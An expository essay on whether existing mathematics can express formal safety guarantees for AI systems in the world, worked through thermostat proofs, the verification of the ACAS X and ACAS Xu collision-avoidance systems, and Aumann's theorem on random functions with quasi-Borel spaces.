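# Whether existing mathematics is expressive enough for formal guarantees about AI systems acting in the world

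## What a formal guarantee about the world is

In formal verification, computer scientists prove that a system behaves as it should. A proof covers every possible input, whereas a test tries only a sample. The method has a good record on systems with clear boundaries. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry cite device drivers and the protocols that keep copies of data consistent inside a computer as traditional successes, and note that the interface between such systems and their surroundings is well defined.

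An AI system that steers an aircraft or runs part of a power grid has no such boundary. A useful proof about it must cover what happens outside the computer, so someone must first describe that mathematically. Researchers disagree about how well existing mathematics can do this. Some think existing frameworks cannot model the world well enough for the proofs to matter, and they propose richer ones. Others think the mathematics is adequate and that the missing thing is knowledge, computing power or a usable specification. The disagreement is easier to judge on concrete cases than in the abstract, and a thermostat is enough to introduce the vocabulary for those cases.

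### A thermostat and its proof

The example comes from *HyTech*, a 1997 paper by Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi on a verification program of the same name. Its world model (a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world responds to the system's actions) includes a temperature x and a heater that is either on or off. The temperature changes at 5 − x degrees per minute while the heater is on and at −x degrees per minute while it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when x reaches 3 and on again when x falls to 1. The heater starts on, with x at 2. Systems like this one, which mix continuous change with discrete steps, are called hybrid systems.

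The specification, a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable, is that the heater runs for less than 40 of the first 60 minutes.

The proof needs only arithmetic. When x is between 1 and 3 degrees, 5 − x is between 2 and 4, so the heater always adds at least 2 degrees per minute, and the climb from 1 to 3 takes at most one minute. Cooling is never faster than 3 degrees per minute, so the fall from 3 to 1 takes at least 40 seconds. The first heating spell starts at 2 degrees and lasts at most half a minute. With the longest possible heating spells and the shortest possible pauses, the heater runs for 36 minutes in an hour, which is less than 40.

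HyTech reaches the same figure automatically. Henzinger and his co-authors add a clock that measures elapsed time and a stopwatch that runs only while the heater is on. The program starts from the initial state, adds every state the system can reach through one more period of heating or cooling or one more switch of the heater, and repeats this until it finds no new states. This took 73 rounds. None of the collected states had the clock at 60 minutes and the stopwatch at 40 or more.

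The proof establishes only that if the temperature changes at these rates and the heater switches at these thresholds, then the heater runs for less than 40 minutes. Suppose someone opens a window, so that the heater adds only 1 degree per minute and the room loses 3 degrees per minute when the heater is off. Each heating spell now lasts two minutes, and the heater runs for 45 minutes of the hour. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to this room because the temperature changes at different rates from the ones it assumes.

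Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the usual notation, M ⊨ P, for "the model M satisfies the property P", and explains that people who verify control systems often add a description E of the environment to make their assumptions explicit. Explicit assumptions can still be hard to spot. *Differential Hoare Logics and Refinement Calculi for Hybrid Systems with Isabelle/HOL* (2019) contains another thermostat proof, written in Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that lets people write definitions and proofs and checks every step). The theorem is that the room's temperature stays between a lower and an upper bound, under four listed assumptions: the constant that governs heating and cooling is positive, the longest interval between temperature readings is not negative, the lower bound is above zero, and the upper bound is below the temperature the heater drives the room towards.

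Nothing on that list requires the thermostat to take readings often. The proof holds even if the thermostat takes one reading a day, because the model includes a guard that ends every stretch of heating or cooling before the temperature crosses a bound. In a real house, that thermostat would let the room go cold. The assumption that the controller always acts in time is built into the model, so an auditor who read only the list would miss it.

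### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same structure on a larger scale, as a general framework for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The framework has three components: a world model, a specification and a verifier, which checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model. Sanjit Seshia's *Sciduction* (2012) had already used this division, describing verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no. It also warns that people usually write the environment model by hand and that an incorrect one can hide bugs.

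In the formal version that Dalrymple and colleagues give, the AI system is a policy π, a rule that picks actions on the basis of past observations and actions. The other pieces are functions:

- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation.
- The specification ψ assigns to each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1.
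- The verifier V computes or estimates the number ψ(π, m), and may return a range of values in place of a single one.

A system counts as guaranteed safe when the verifier's output for it lies in a permissible set. For the thermostat, ψ could be the probability that the heater's running time stays under 40 minutes, and the permissible set could contain only the value 1.

Because the world model is defined as a set of probability distributions, the modeller can leave open which one is right. A set with only one member is an ordinary probabilistic model. A larger set leaves room for nondeterminism, a choice left open with no probabilities attached to the options. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, by Henzinger, gives an example with another thermostat, whose heater may come on at any moment after the temperature drops below 19 degrees and must come on by the time it reaches 18. The model assigns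 no probabilities to these moments, and a proof has to work for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way. The world model would include a class of possible behaviours for each human, and the verifier would have to validate the specification for every behaviour in the class.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for instance that the thermostat never sends the "on" signal when its sensor reads more than 3. A guarantee about outcomes, such as whether the room is warm or a person comes to harm, also requires a description of how the outputs lead to those outcomes.

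The framework has eleven levels of verifier, from no quantitative guarantee (level 0) through several kinds of testing to a sound upper bound on the probability of failure (level 9) and a proof short enough for people to read (level 10). Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can bound how much of the space of possibilities it has not covered.

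At the upper end, the result is a proof certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies the property claimed. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) reproduces a log in which KeYmaera X, a prover for hybrid systems, works through a proof that a temperature stays below its maximum. The proof depends on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true through every round of the control loop. Finding a suitable invariant takes ingenuity, but once KeYmaera X had a candidate, it needed 16 milliseconds to confirm that the condition holds at the start. Because certificates are easier to check than to find, people can use a trusted checker to vet proofs from sources they don't trust.

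In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the paper behind a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple (2023) bets that it will eventually be possible to model the world well enough for such certificates to be meaningful. Critics doubt that anyone can do this.

### Why an inaccurate model can still support a guarantee

The hand proof above used only bounds on the rates, with heating between 2 and 4 degrees per minute and cooling between 1 and 3, instead of the exact heating rate, 5 − x. This looser model is wrong as a description of the room, since it allows the temperature to climb at 4 degrees per minute all the way up, which the original equation does not. But it also allows every temperature course that the original equation allows. So if no course in the looser model keeps the heater on for 40 minutes, no course in the original does either.

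This is a sound over-approximation, meaning a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. A guarantee can hold even though all models are inaccurate, as long as the model's errors only add behaviours and never exclude real ones. The model also doesn't have to be complete, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, because the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. For example, the thermostat model omits humidity, and can do so for a claim about heater minutes.

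Looseness has a price, which one can read off in minutes of heating:

| Model of the thermostat | Most heating in the first hour |
|---|---|
| Heating rate anywhere from 2 to 4 | 36 minutes |
| Heating rate 3 to 4 below 2 degrees, 2 to 3 above | 33⅓ minutes |
| Exact equations | about 23.3 minutes |

Henzinger and colleagues report the first two figures, and the third follows from solving the equations. If the specification had required less than 35 minutes, the coarse model would have produced a false alarm, an apparent violation that cannot occur in the real thermostat, and the finer model would have ruled it out. If the specification had required less than 30, neither model could have proved it, even though it is true by a wide margin. One can keep subdividing, but each refinement adds operating modes to the model and requires more computation. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*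 predicts that an environment as open as a street full of people would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless in practice.

We can prove by algebra that 5 − x stays between 2 and 4, but whether a particular room heats at between 2 and 4 degrees per minute has to be measured, and with the window open it doesn't. The modeller could widen the interval to run from 1 to 4, which covers the draughty room too, but the worst case then rises to 45 minutes and the 40-minute guarantee no longer holds. More cautious assumptions about the world give weaker guarantees, whichever formalism the modeller chooses.

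The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2024) invited questions about what proofs in physics and engineering models can deliver in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, a post to a mailing list on guaranteed safe AI. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig replied that one can only prove things about a formal model and that all models are wrong to some extent, so it is unclear what the seeming guarantee guarantees.

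A footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives part of an answer to Heitzig. Suppose a specification covers n steps, and we have reason to believe that the world model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, and about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. Calculating the bound therefore requires a value for ε, which has to come from evidence about the world rather than from the proof. Such evidence is easier to gather for a thermostat than for a society.

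### Four complaints under one name

Expressiveness covers what a framework can state, how briefly it can state it, and whether it can combine statements about parts into one about the whole. People who call a framework "not expressive enough" may mean that it falls short in any of these ways. Sometimes they mean that a statement is hard to check, which is a separate problem. The thermostat gives a simple example of each.

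A framework may be unable to express a given requirement. In HyLTL, a logic for hybrid systems, "the room always stays between 15 and 25 degrees" is written G (x ≥ 15 ∧ x ≤ 25), where G means "always" (*HyLTL*, 2013). But the original HyTech model cannot express the 40-minute limit on heating, because its states consist only of a temperature and a heater setting. "2 degrees, heater on" is the same state in the fifth minute as in the fifty-fifth, so no condition on these states can limit accumulated heating. The clock and the stopwatch were added to make the limit expressible.

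A framework can sometimes state a guarantee, but only at a length that nobody can use. When Henzinger and his co-authors join a two-mode thermostat to a three-mode monitor, the combined model has two times three, or six, modes. Thirty devices with two modes each have over a billion combinations. A world model verified against the basic laws of physics is the extreme case, and Dalrymple and colleagues call the idea very ambitious. They expect immense computational complexity to be among the main obstacles, and suggest building such models up from approximate modules.

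Composition means building a model or proof of a whole from models or proofs of its parts. It can fail even when each part is correct on its own. For example, a sensible model of a controller must not force infinitely many switches into a finite period. Henzinger observes that two models can each meet this requirement while their combination violates it. Anyone who verified the parts separately then has to verify the whole from scratch. Composition is even harder when the parts use different kinds of mathematics and there is no agreed rule for joining them.

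Last, a framework may express a specification briefly and in pieces that can be combined, yet leave nobody able to check it. A problem is decidable if some algorithm that always halts solves it for every input. Henzinger reports that whether a system can reach a given mode is decidable for models with only clocks, but becomes undecidable when a single stopwatch is added. The heating limit required both a clock and a stopwatch. The HyTech computation was sure to end only because the clock was stopped at 60 minutes. The extension that made the specification expressible therefore also removed the general guarantee of an answer, and proposals for richer frameworks have to account for that.

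### What Lean can encode

None of these complaints is about the foundations of mathematics. Mathematicians can build nearly all known mathematics out of set theory, and proof assistants have foundations of comparable strength. Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that Lean, a widely used proof assistant, and its rivals can encode all of mathematics, including the foundations of physics, engineering, computer science and economics, and Lean's main library already contains most of an undergraduate mathematics course.

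This seems right as a claim about what one can encode, apart from some exotic set theory. If so, "existing mathematics cannot express this" is false when read literally. The proposed replacements confirm this, since their inventors define them in ordinary mathematics.

This leaves open whether anyone has a good framework to work in. Programmers could write any program in machine code, but programming languages are still worth developing. Isabelle could already encode hybrid systems in principle. *Differential Hoare Logics and Refinement Calculi for Hybrid Systems with Isabelle/HOL* added a rule for each way of building up a control program, and some automation that uses the rules to reduce a claim about a thermostat to a handful of inequalities. These additions left the foundations unchanged but let a person get much more done. The thermostat proof, for example, then took a few lines.

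The Lean point also doesn't settle whether a check will finish, or whether the encoded model accurately describes anything real. On the first question, Omohundro reasonably replies that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design their own systems to be verifiable. This works for the thermostat but helps less with the room and the people in it, because nobody designed them to be verifiable.

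The remaining complaint is about working frameworks, which are the definitions, theorems and tools people use to describe a piece of the world and prove something about it. Each of the eight cases raises a different question about these frameworks.

- Aircraft collision avoidance: how much can a guarantee deliver when existing mathematics is good enough?
- Random functions: can standard probability theory treat a randomly chosen function as freely as a randomly chosen number?
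- Chance combined with ignorance: can one model hold both known odds and choices that have no odds, and still fit together with other models?
- Learning: what can anyone prove about a learner when the true world is not among its hypotheses?
- The electricity grid: how does one join models that come from different kinds of mathematics?
- "No more harm than doing nothing": can anyone state this precisely, and could a verifier then check it?
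- The Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA: can a single language accommodate many kinds of model?
- Screening DNA orders: is mathematics the thing that is missing, or is it biology?

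## Aircraft collision avoidance: a guarantee existing mathematics can give

Airliners carry a system that watches for other aircraft and, when one comes too close, tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing the first such system, TCAS, in the 1970s and later designed a replacement, ACAS X. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used formal proof to check ACAS X while the FAA's team was still developing it. Their logic was expressive enough to state and prove the guarantee they wanted.

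ACAS X bases its advice on a large table of scores. The designers modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They penalized near-collisions heavily and disturbing the pilot lightly, and a computer worked out the best-scoring action for each situation. In flight, the system interpolates between the nearest table entries and issues one of 16 advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", or reports "clear of conflict".

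The harm to avoid has an exact definition. A near mid-air collision occurs when another aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the aircraft that carries ACAS X. Nobody can prove that ACAS X always prevents this, because two aircraft may already be too close for any advice to help. The table is also too big to verify directly. So the researchers first worked out, without looking at the table, when each advisory is safe, and then compared the table with their answer.

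### Hybrid programs and "after every run"

The collision-avoidance model is written in differential dynamic logic, the logic behind the prover KeYmaera X. Models in this logic are hybrid programs, which look like ordinary code except that one instruction lets time pass while the variables change according to a differential equation.

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | set x to the value e |
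| x := ∗ | set x to any value at all |
| ?Q | continue if Q is true, otherwise discard this run |
| α; β | run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | run either α or β |
| {x′ = f & Q} | let x change at rate f for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| α∗ | repeat α any number of times |

Most such programs have infinitely many runs. The formula [α] Q means that Q is true after every run of the program α. Since a run may stop at any moment of the motion, if Q is true after every run, it is also true throughout the motion.

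*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), a paper that reuses the ACAS X proof, gives the safety theorem in a compact form:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)∗] nocol

To the left of the arrow, init sets the signs of a few constants, and L requires the intruder to be in the region where the current advisory is safe. In each round of the loop, ACAS X either issues a new advisory for which L holds or keeps the old one (skip). The pilot then picks a vertical acceleration a, and the aircraft move. The horizontal distance r shrinks at the closing speed, the vertical speed v changes at rate a, and the intruder's relative height h changes at rate −v. The conclusion, nocol, is that the intruder stays outside the puck.

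The motion step assumes that the pilot obeys advisories. After a "climb" advisory, the model lets time pass only while the aircraft is climbing at the required speed or accelerating towards it at some minimum rate. A flight in which the pilot ignores the advisory is therefore not a run of the program, and the theorem does not cover it. The guard in the Isabelle thermostat excluded late readings in the same way.

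A claim about every run is also trivially true when there are no runs. Without the skip option, ACAS X would have to find a new safe advisory in every round. If none existed, the program would get stuck and the theorem would hold trivially.

### A safe region from one acceleration bound

Suppose two aircraft fly level at the same altitude, straight at each other, each at 400 feet per second (about 240 knots). ACAS X issues one pilot an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. The model assumes she accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared.

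The slowest climb that still counts as obeying goes as follows:

- She reaches 25 feet per second after about 3.1 seconds and has by then gained 25² / (2 × 8.04), or about 39 feet.
- From then on, her height gain after t seconds is 25t − 39 feet.
- She needs 100 feet, and 25t − 39 reaches 100 after about 5.6 seconds.
- The aircraft close at 800 feet per second, so in that time the gap shrinks by about 4,400 feet. It must still be 500 feet at the end.

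The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder is more than about 4,900 feet away. A pilot who accelerates harder or climbs faster is higher at every moment, so the slowest climb is the worst case and this one curve covers every pilot who follows the advisory.

If the intruder starts h feet above or below, the same reasoning gives the condition h < (25/800)(r − 500) − 39 − 100 for distances beyond about 3,000 feet. At shorter distances, a different corner or side of the puck sets the limit. The full condition has six pieces and uses letters in place of the numbers, so the FAA can change the reaction time or the required climb rate without redoing the proof. The condition also covers aircraft that meet at an angle. As long as both fly straight, the encounter is head-on when viewed in the vertical plane along the intruder's relative path, with a narrower puck.

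Real pilots need time to react. The FAA's specification allows five seconds for most advisories. A cautious model also has to allow for what the pilot does in the meantime, which may include starting to descend. The required distance grows quickly:

| What the pilot does after "climb" | Time needed | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Complies at once | 5.6 s | 4,900 ft |
| Flies level for 5 s, then complies | 10.6 s | 8,900 ft |
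| Accelerates downwards at g/3 for 3 s, then complies | 17.1 s | 14,100 ft |

The safety proof uses a quantified version of the region, which requires that the intruder be outside the puck at every later time t if the pilot follows the slowest permitted climb. This makes the loop easy to handle, because if the intruder will be outside the puck at all later times, that is still true after some of that time has passed. The condition therefore still holds after each round.

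Quantifiers are slow to evaluate, though, and the comparison with the table needed a formula without quantifiers that a computer could check billions of times. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) explains that algorithms can remove quantifiers from statements about real numbers, but with 18 variables they would not have finished in reasonable time. The researchers instead built the six-piece formula by hand and proved the two versions equivalent. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the ACAS X proof took people hundreds of hours of interaction with the prover. That labour went into the arithmetic rather than into finding a language for the claim. The 2022 method generates the quantifier-free formula automatically from the trajectory.

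### Comparing the real tables with the proved regions

In a first comparison, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined 4,461,600 head-on situations in a 2014 version of the table. In 44,306 of them, about 1 per cent, the advisory lay outside its safe region. No advisory would have worked in 11,524 of these because the intruder was too close, but a different advisory would have been safe in the other 32,782.

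Jeannin and colleagues then checked all 648,591,384,375 grid points of the next version. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory was outside its safe region while another advisory was inside its own. They found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent of the points, with a three-second pilot delay and 15.6 billion with no delay.

In one of these, the equipped aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the intruder, 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. If both continue, they will cross in altitude well before they meet horizontally. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, the intruder keeps descending, and about 20 seconds later they are 67 feet apart vertically. The researchers traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the development team began improving them.

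Many other counterexamples were false alarms. In the model, the pilot follows an advisory forever, whereas ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens or reverses it later, to avoid bothering pilots unnecessarily. After the designers objected, Jeannin and colleagues proved a theorem for "safeable" advisories, meaning those that are safe or that a later advisory can still make safe. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how sharply the pilot reacts. Checking all the combinations took about eight days on a 480-core cluster.

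The surviving counterexamples are more worrying. In one, both aircraft are descending, the intruder is 300 feet higher and 1,500 feet away, and they close slowly. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. No later advisory can then separate them, because the fastest descent available is only 500 feet per minute faster than the current one. An instruction to climb instead would have separated them.

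The refined theorem has a gap of the kind that skip was meant to prevent. It guarantees safety as long as ACAS X keeps finding safeable advisories. The researchers expected that it always could, but they did not prove it.

Checking the grid points of the table also doesn't cover the states between them. ACAS X interpolates, so an advisory can score best in the middle of a cell without scoring best at any corner. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The comparison also left out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground or when two equipped aircraft coordinate. The theorems about the regions are complete. For ACAS X itself, the work produced a long list of suspicious situations and some design changes. These are valuable, but they don't prove that following the system's advice avoids collisions.

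### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises weak or strong turns to the left or right. Its table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so developers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLU units, and five outputs, which are scores for each advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.

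Earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) set out in *Reluplex* to cover every possible input. A ReLU network becomes linear once one knows which units have positive inputs. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, can then search for an input that violates a given property. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of positive and non-positive inputs. Reluplex therefore lets a unit's output temporarily differ from the ReLU of its input, corrects these mismatches one by one, and splits into cases only when a unit needs repeated correction. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, but on these networks the number of splits stayed far below the worst case.

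Some of the ten properties they checked:

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| Intruder near and coming from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
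| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample in 1 network | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a mismatch between the network and the table that simulations had already shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex's proofs relied on ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but could not guarantee that it never affected a result.

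The ACAS Xu networks have since become a standard benchmark. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on a contest with seven ranked tools and 25 benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. The time limits for the questions in each benchmark may total at most six hours, whereas Reluplex had taken 110 hours on a single property. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes upper and lower bounds on every unit, layer by layer, usually on a graphics processor. These bounds give a sound over-approximation of the network's possible outputs. If they are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into cases and tries again.

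The tools now accept many kinds of network, including transformers, and the benchmarks include image classifiers much larger than ACAS Xu. A typical property for these classifiers is that no small change to one given image changes its label. That covers only images very close to the given one, whereas an ACAS Xu property covers a whole class of encounters. One of the ranked tools, NNV, has a statistical method that scales better to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

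Under the scoring rules, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that claims a violation has to produce the offending input, which anyone can run through the network. A tool that claims a proof does not have to supply evidence, so a faulty proof can earn full marks unless another tool finds a counterexample. Proof certificates would let others check these claims, and the Reluplex paper had already listed them as future work.

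### From the network to the aircraft

Each property in the table above is open-loop, meaning that it specifies a network's output for given inputs in a single use. Collision avoidance is a closed-loop property because each advisory changes the flight path and therefore the network's next inputs. A network could advise "weak left" one second and "weak right" the next, each reasonable on its own, while the aircraft flies more or less straight on. Genin, Papusha and colleagues list the cumulative effect of many decisions among the main difficulties in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*.

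A safe region can turn the closed-loop question into an open-loop one. If a network never gives an advisory outside the region where that advisory is safe, the theorem about the region covers the whole flight. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with the ACAS X regions for this reason. The regions above are for climbing and descending, so ACAS Xu would need similar regions for turns.

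One can also check the whole loop of advisories and aircraft motion by dividing the possible encounters into small cells. A network verifier finds every advisory the network might give in each cell, and the equations of motion give every cell the aircraft might enter next. If no chain of cells leads into the puck, the aircraft is safe in the model. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports closed-loop proofs of this kind for two systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. Both are open-source imitations of early ACAS X versions, because some of the real systems were not public.

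The early ACAS Xu networks did not always prevent collisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions to the situations that lead to them, using an approximation that rounds the network's inputs to a grid. They found the system unsafe even with perfect sensors, instant compliance, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that only flies straight. Most verification research on these networks had concerned open-loop properties, and many of those had been correctly proved without ruling out collisions. The mathematics for checking closed-loop safety already existed, but it takes more computation, and fewer people had studied the problem.

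### Checking the model in flight

An onboard computer can check some of the model's assumptions about aircraft and pilots during the flight. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives such checks from the verified model. It turns the hybrid program into a condition on two successive readings, which holds if the model could have produced the second from the first.

In the head-on example, the model predicts that the distance falls by 800 feet in a second and that the relative height changes only as the equipped aircraft climbs. If the relative height changes by an extra 20 feet, the intruder is violating the model's assumption that it flies level. If the reaction time is over and the equipped aircraft is neither climbing at 25 feet per second nor accelerating towards that rate, the pilot is not complying. In either case, the proof no longer applies to this flight, and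 the monitor can report this immediately.

A monitor can also check decisions before they take effect. Jeannin and colleagues discuss comparing each advisory from the ACAS X table with the safe regions and replacing it if a safer one exists. The monitor only has to check the aircraft's current situation, which avoids the problem of checking half a trillion points. The guarantee then no longer depends on the table, or on a neural network used in its place, but this adds another decision-making component to a certified system. The researchers also considered building the safe regions into the optimisation that produces the table, or adding them to the score corrections that ACAS X already makes in flight.

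Monitoring detects a broken assumption only after it breaks, when there may no longer be a safe advisory to switch to. It also relies on the same sensors as the system it monitors. If an altimeter is off by a constant 50 feet, the monitor would miss the error because successive readings would still fit the model.

### Pilots, sensors and the reasons it worked

The equations of motion are well established, but the figures for pilot response come from earlier research on human reactions. For most advisories, the model assumes that pilots respond within five seconds and accelerate at a quarter of gravity. For strengthened advisories, it assumes three seconds and a third of gravity. No theorem can prove that pilots will respond this way. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave one crew opposite instructions.

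The ACAS X theorems also assume that the intruder flies in a straight line. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relaxed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They proved that, from certain regions, the equipped aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the intruder does within set limits. The limits are necessary because nobody can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more agile. Richer mathematics helped here by replacing an implausible assumption with a milder one, but someone still has to find out how sharply real intruders manoeuvre.

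The comparison with the table assumed that every position and speed was known exactly. Enlarging the puck can allow for sensor errors, but only if the errors have a known maximum. If altitude readings may be off by 50 feet, the climbing pilot in the earlier example needs 150 feet of separation, which takes two more seconds and adds 1,600 feet to the safe distance.

The proofs succeeded within these assumptions, largely because the problem is small. The safe regions depend only on a distance, a height and a few speeds. No algorithm can decide in general which states a hybrid system will reach, so people had to find the safe regions themselves, and there were few enough variables to draw the regions on paper. The model did not cover several intruders at once, and combining many such models is a separate problem. The physics is also simple and known, since an aircraft's height can be calculated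 from its acceleration with school mathematics. Harm is defined geometrically, as an intruder entering the puck, so engineers, regulators and logicians could all use the same definition, and anyone with a radar recording can check whether it happened.

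## Random functions: a gap in standard probability theory

In the ACAS X proofs, every unknown was a number, such as a closing speed or a pilot's delay. Sometimes the unknown is a whole function. When a doctor starts a patient on a new drug, for example, the unknown is a curve that gives the patient's response to each possible dose. A program that recommends doses could represent this uncertainty as a probability distribution over curves and narrow it after each measurement. The patient may also absorb more or less of the drug than planned, so to predict the response, the program has to apply a random curve to a random dose.

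Standard probability theory provably has no general way to do this, whereas most claims that a framework is not expressive enough are matters of judgement.

### Aumann's theorem

Standard probability theory gives probabilities only to certain sets of outcomes. For a random real number, these are the Borel sets, which are the intervals and all sets built from them by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. More generally, a measurable space is a set together with a chosen collection of subsets, closed under the same operations. The subsets in this collection are called measurable, and only they have probabilities. A function is measurable if, for every measurable set of outputs, the inputs that give those outputs form a measurable set. So if the doctor knows the curve and it is measurable, the doses at which the response exceeds 9 form a Borel set, which has a probability.

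When both the curve and the dose are uncertain, a rectangle U × V is the set of pairs with the curve in U and the dose in V. We get all the measurable sets of pairs by starting with rectangles and repeatedly taking complements and countable unions.

To treat the curve as random, one therefore has to choose which sets of curves are measurable. If the curve can be any measurable function from the reals to the reals, the operation that takes a function f and a number x and returns f(x) is not measurable under any choice, even one that makes every set of functions measurable. Robert Aumann proved this in 1961, and *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) states his theorem in this form. The problem arises only when f and x vary together. For a fixed dose, one can easily choose the measurable sets so that "the response to this dose exceeds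 9" has a probability.

The proof uses the rank of each Borel set, which is the number of steps needed to build it from intervals. Intervals have rank zero, and each step adds complements and countable unions of the sets built so far. Some Borel sets need one or two steps, but others need infinitely many, because one can combine sets from all the finite steps and continue from there. Every Borel set has a countable rank, but there is no highest rank.

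Suppose that some choice of measurable sets did make application measurable, and look only at curves whose values are all 0 or 1.

- The set of pairs (f, x) with f(x) = 1 would be measurable, so one could build it from countably many rectangles U × V in countably many steps.
- Now fix one curve f. Each rectangle contributes either all of V or nothing, and the same steps build the set of doses at which f equals 1.
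- There are only countably many Vs, so a single countable bound covers all their ranks. Adding the steps gives a slightly larger countable bound, which is the same for every f.
- But f could equal 1 exactly on a Borel set whose rank is above that bound, which is a contradiction.

The theorem matters most to people who design probabilistic programming languages, such as Church, Venture and Anglican. In these languages, a program draws random numbers and compares its results with observed data, and a general-purpose algorithm computes the resulting probabilities. Programs can also take functions as inputs and return them as outputs. Proving things about programs in general requires a rule that gives each piece of a program a mathematical meaning and combines those meanings. The usual rule interprets each type of data as a measurable space. It fails for the type "function from reals to reals",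 because there is no measurable space of all such functions in which applying a function to an argument is a measurable operation. Many individual programs still make sense, but someone has to justify each one separately.

### Quasi-Borel spaces

Heunen and colleagues propose closing this gap by starting from random elements instead of measurable sets. All randomness comes from a single random real number r, and a random curve is a rule that turns r into a curve. One number is enough because its digits can encode a sequence of independent random numbers.

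A quasi-Borel space is a set X together with a collection of rules from the reals to X, the permitted random elements. The collection has to satisfy three conditions:

- It contains every constant rule, which ignores r and always returns the same element.
- If it contains a rule α, and g is a measurable function from the reals to the reals, then it contains the rule that first computes g(r) and then applies α.
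- If one cuts the real line into countably many Borel pieces and uses a different rule from the collection on each piece, it contains the combined rule.

A function between two quasi-Borel spaces is measurable if it turns permitted random elements into permitted random elements. A probability distribution on X consists of a permitted random element α and an ordinary distribution for its real-valued input r. The expected value of a quantity F is the average of F(α(r)) over r, computed by ordinary integration on the real line.

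For the real numbers, the permitted rules are the measurable functions. For curves, a rule α is permitted if α(r)(x) is a measurable function of the two real numbers r and x. This definition doesn't require specifying which sets of curves are measurable, so Aumann's difficulty doesn't arise. If α is a random curve and δ a random dose, the response is α(r)(δ(r)), which is measurable because it is a composition of measurable functions of real numbers.

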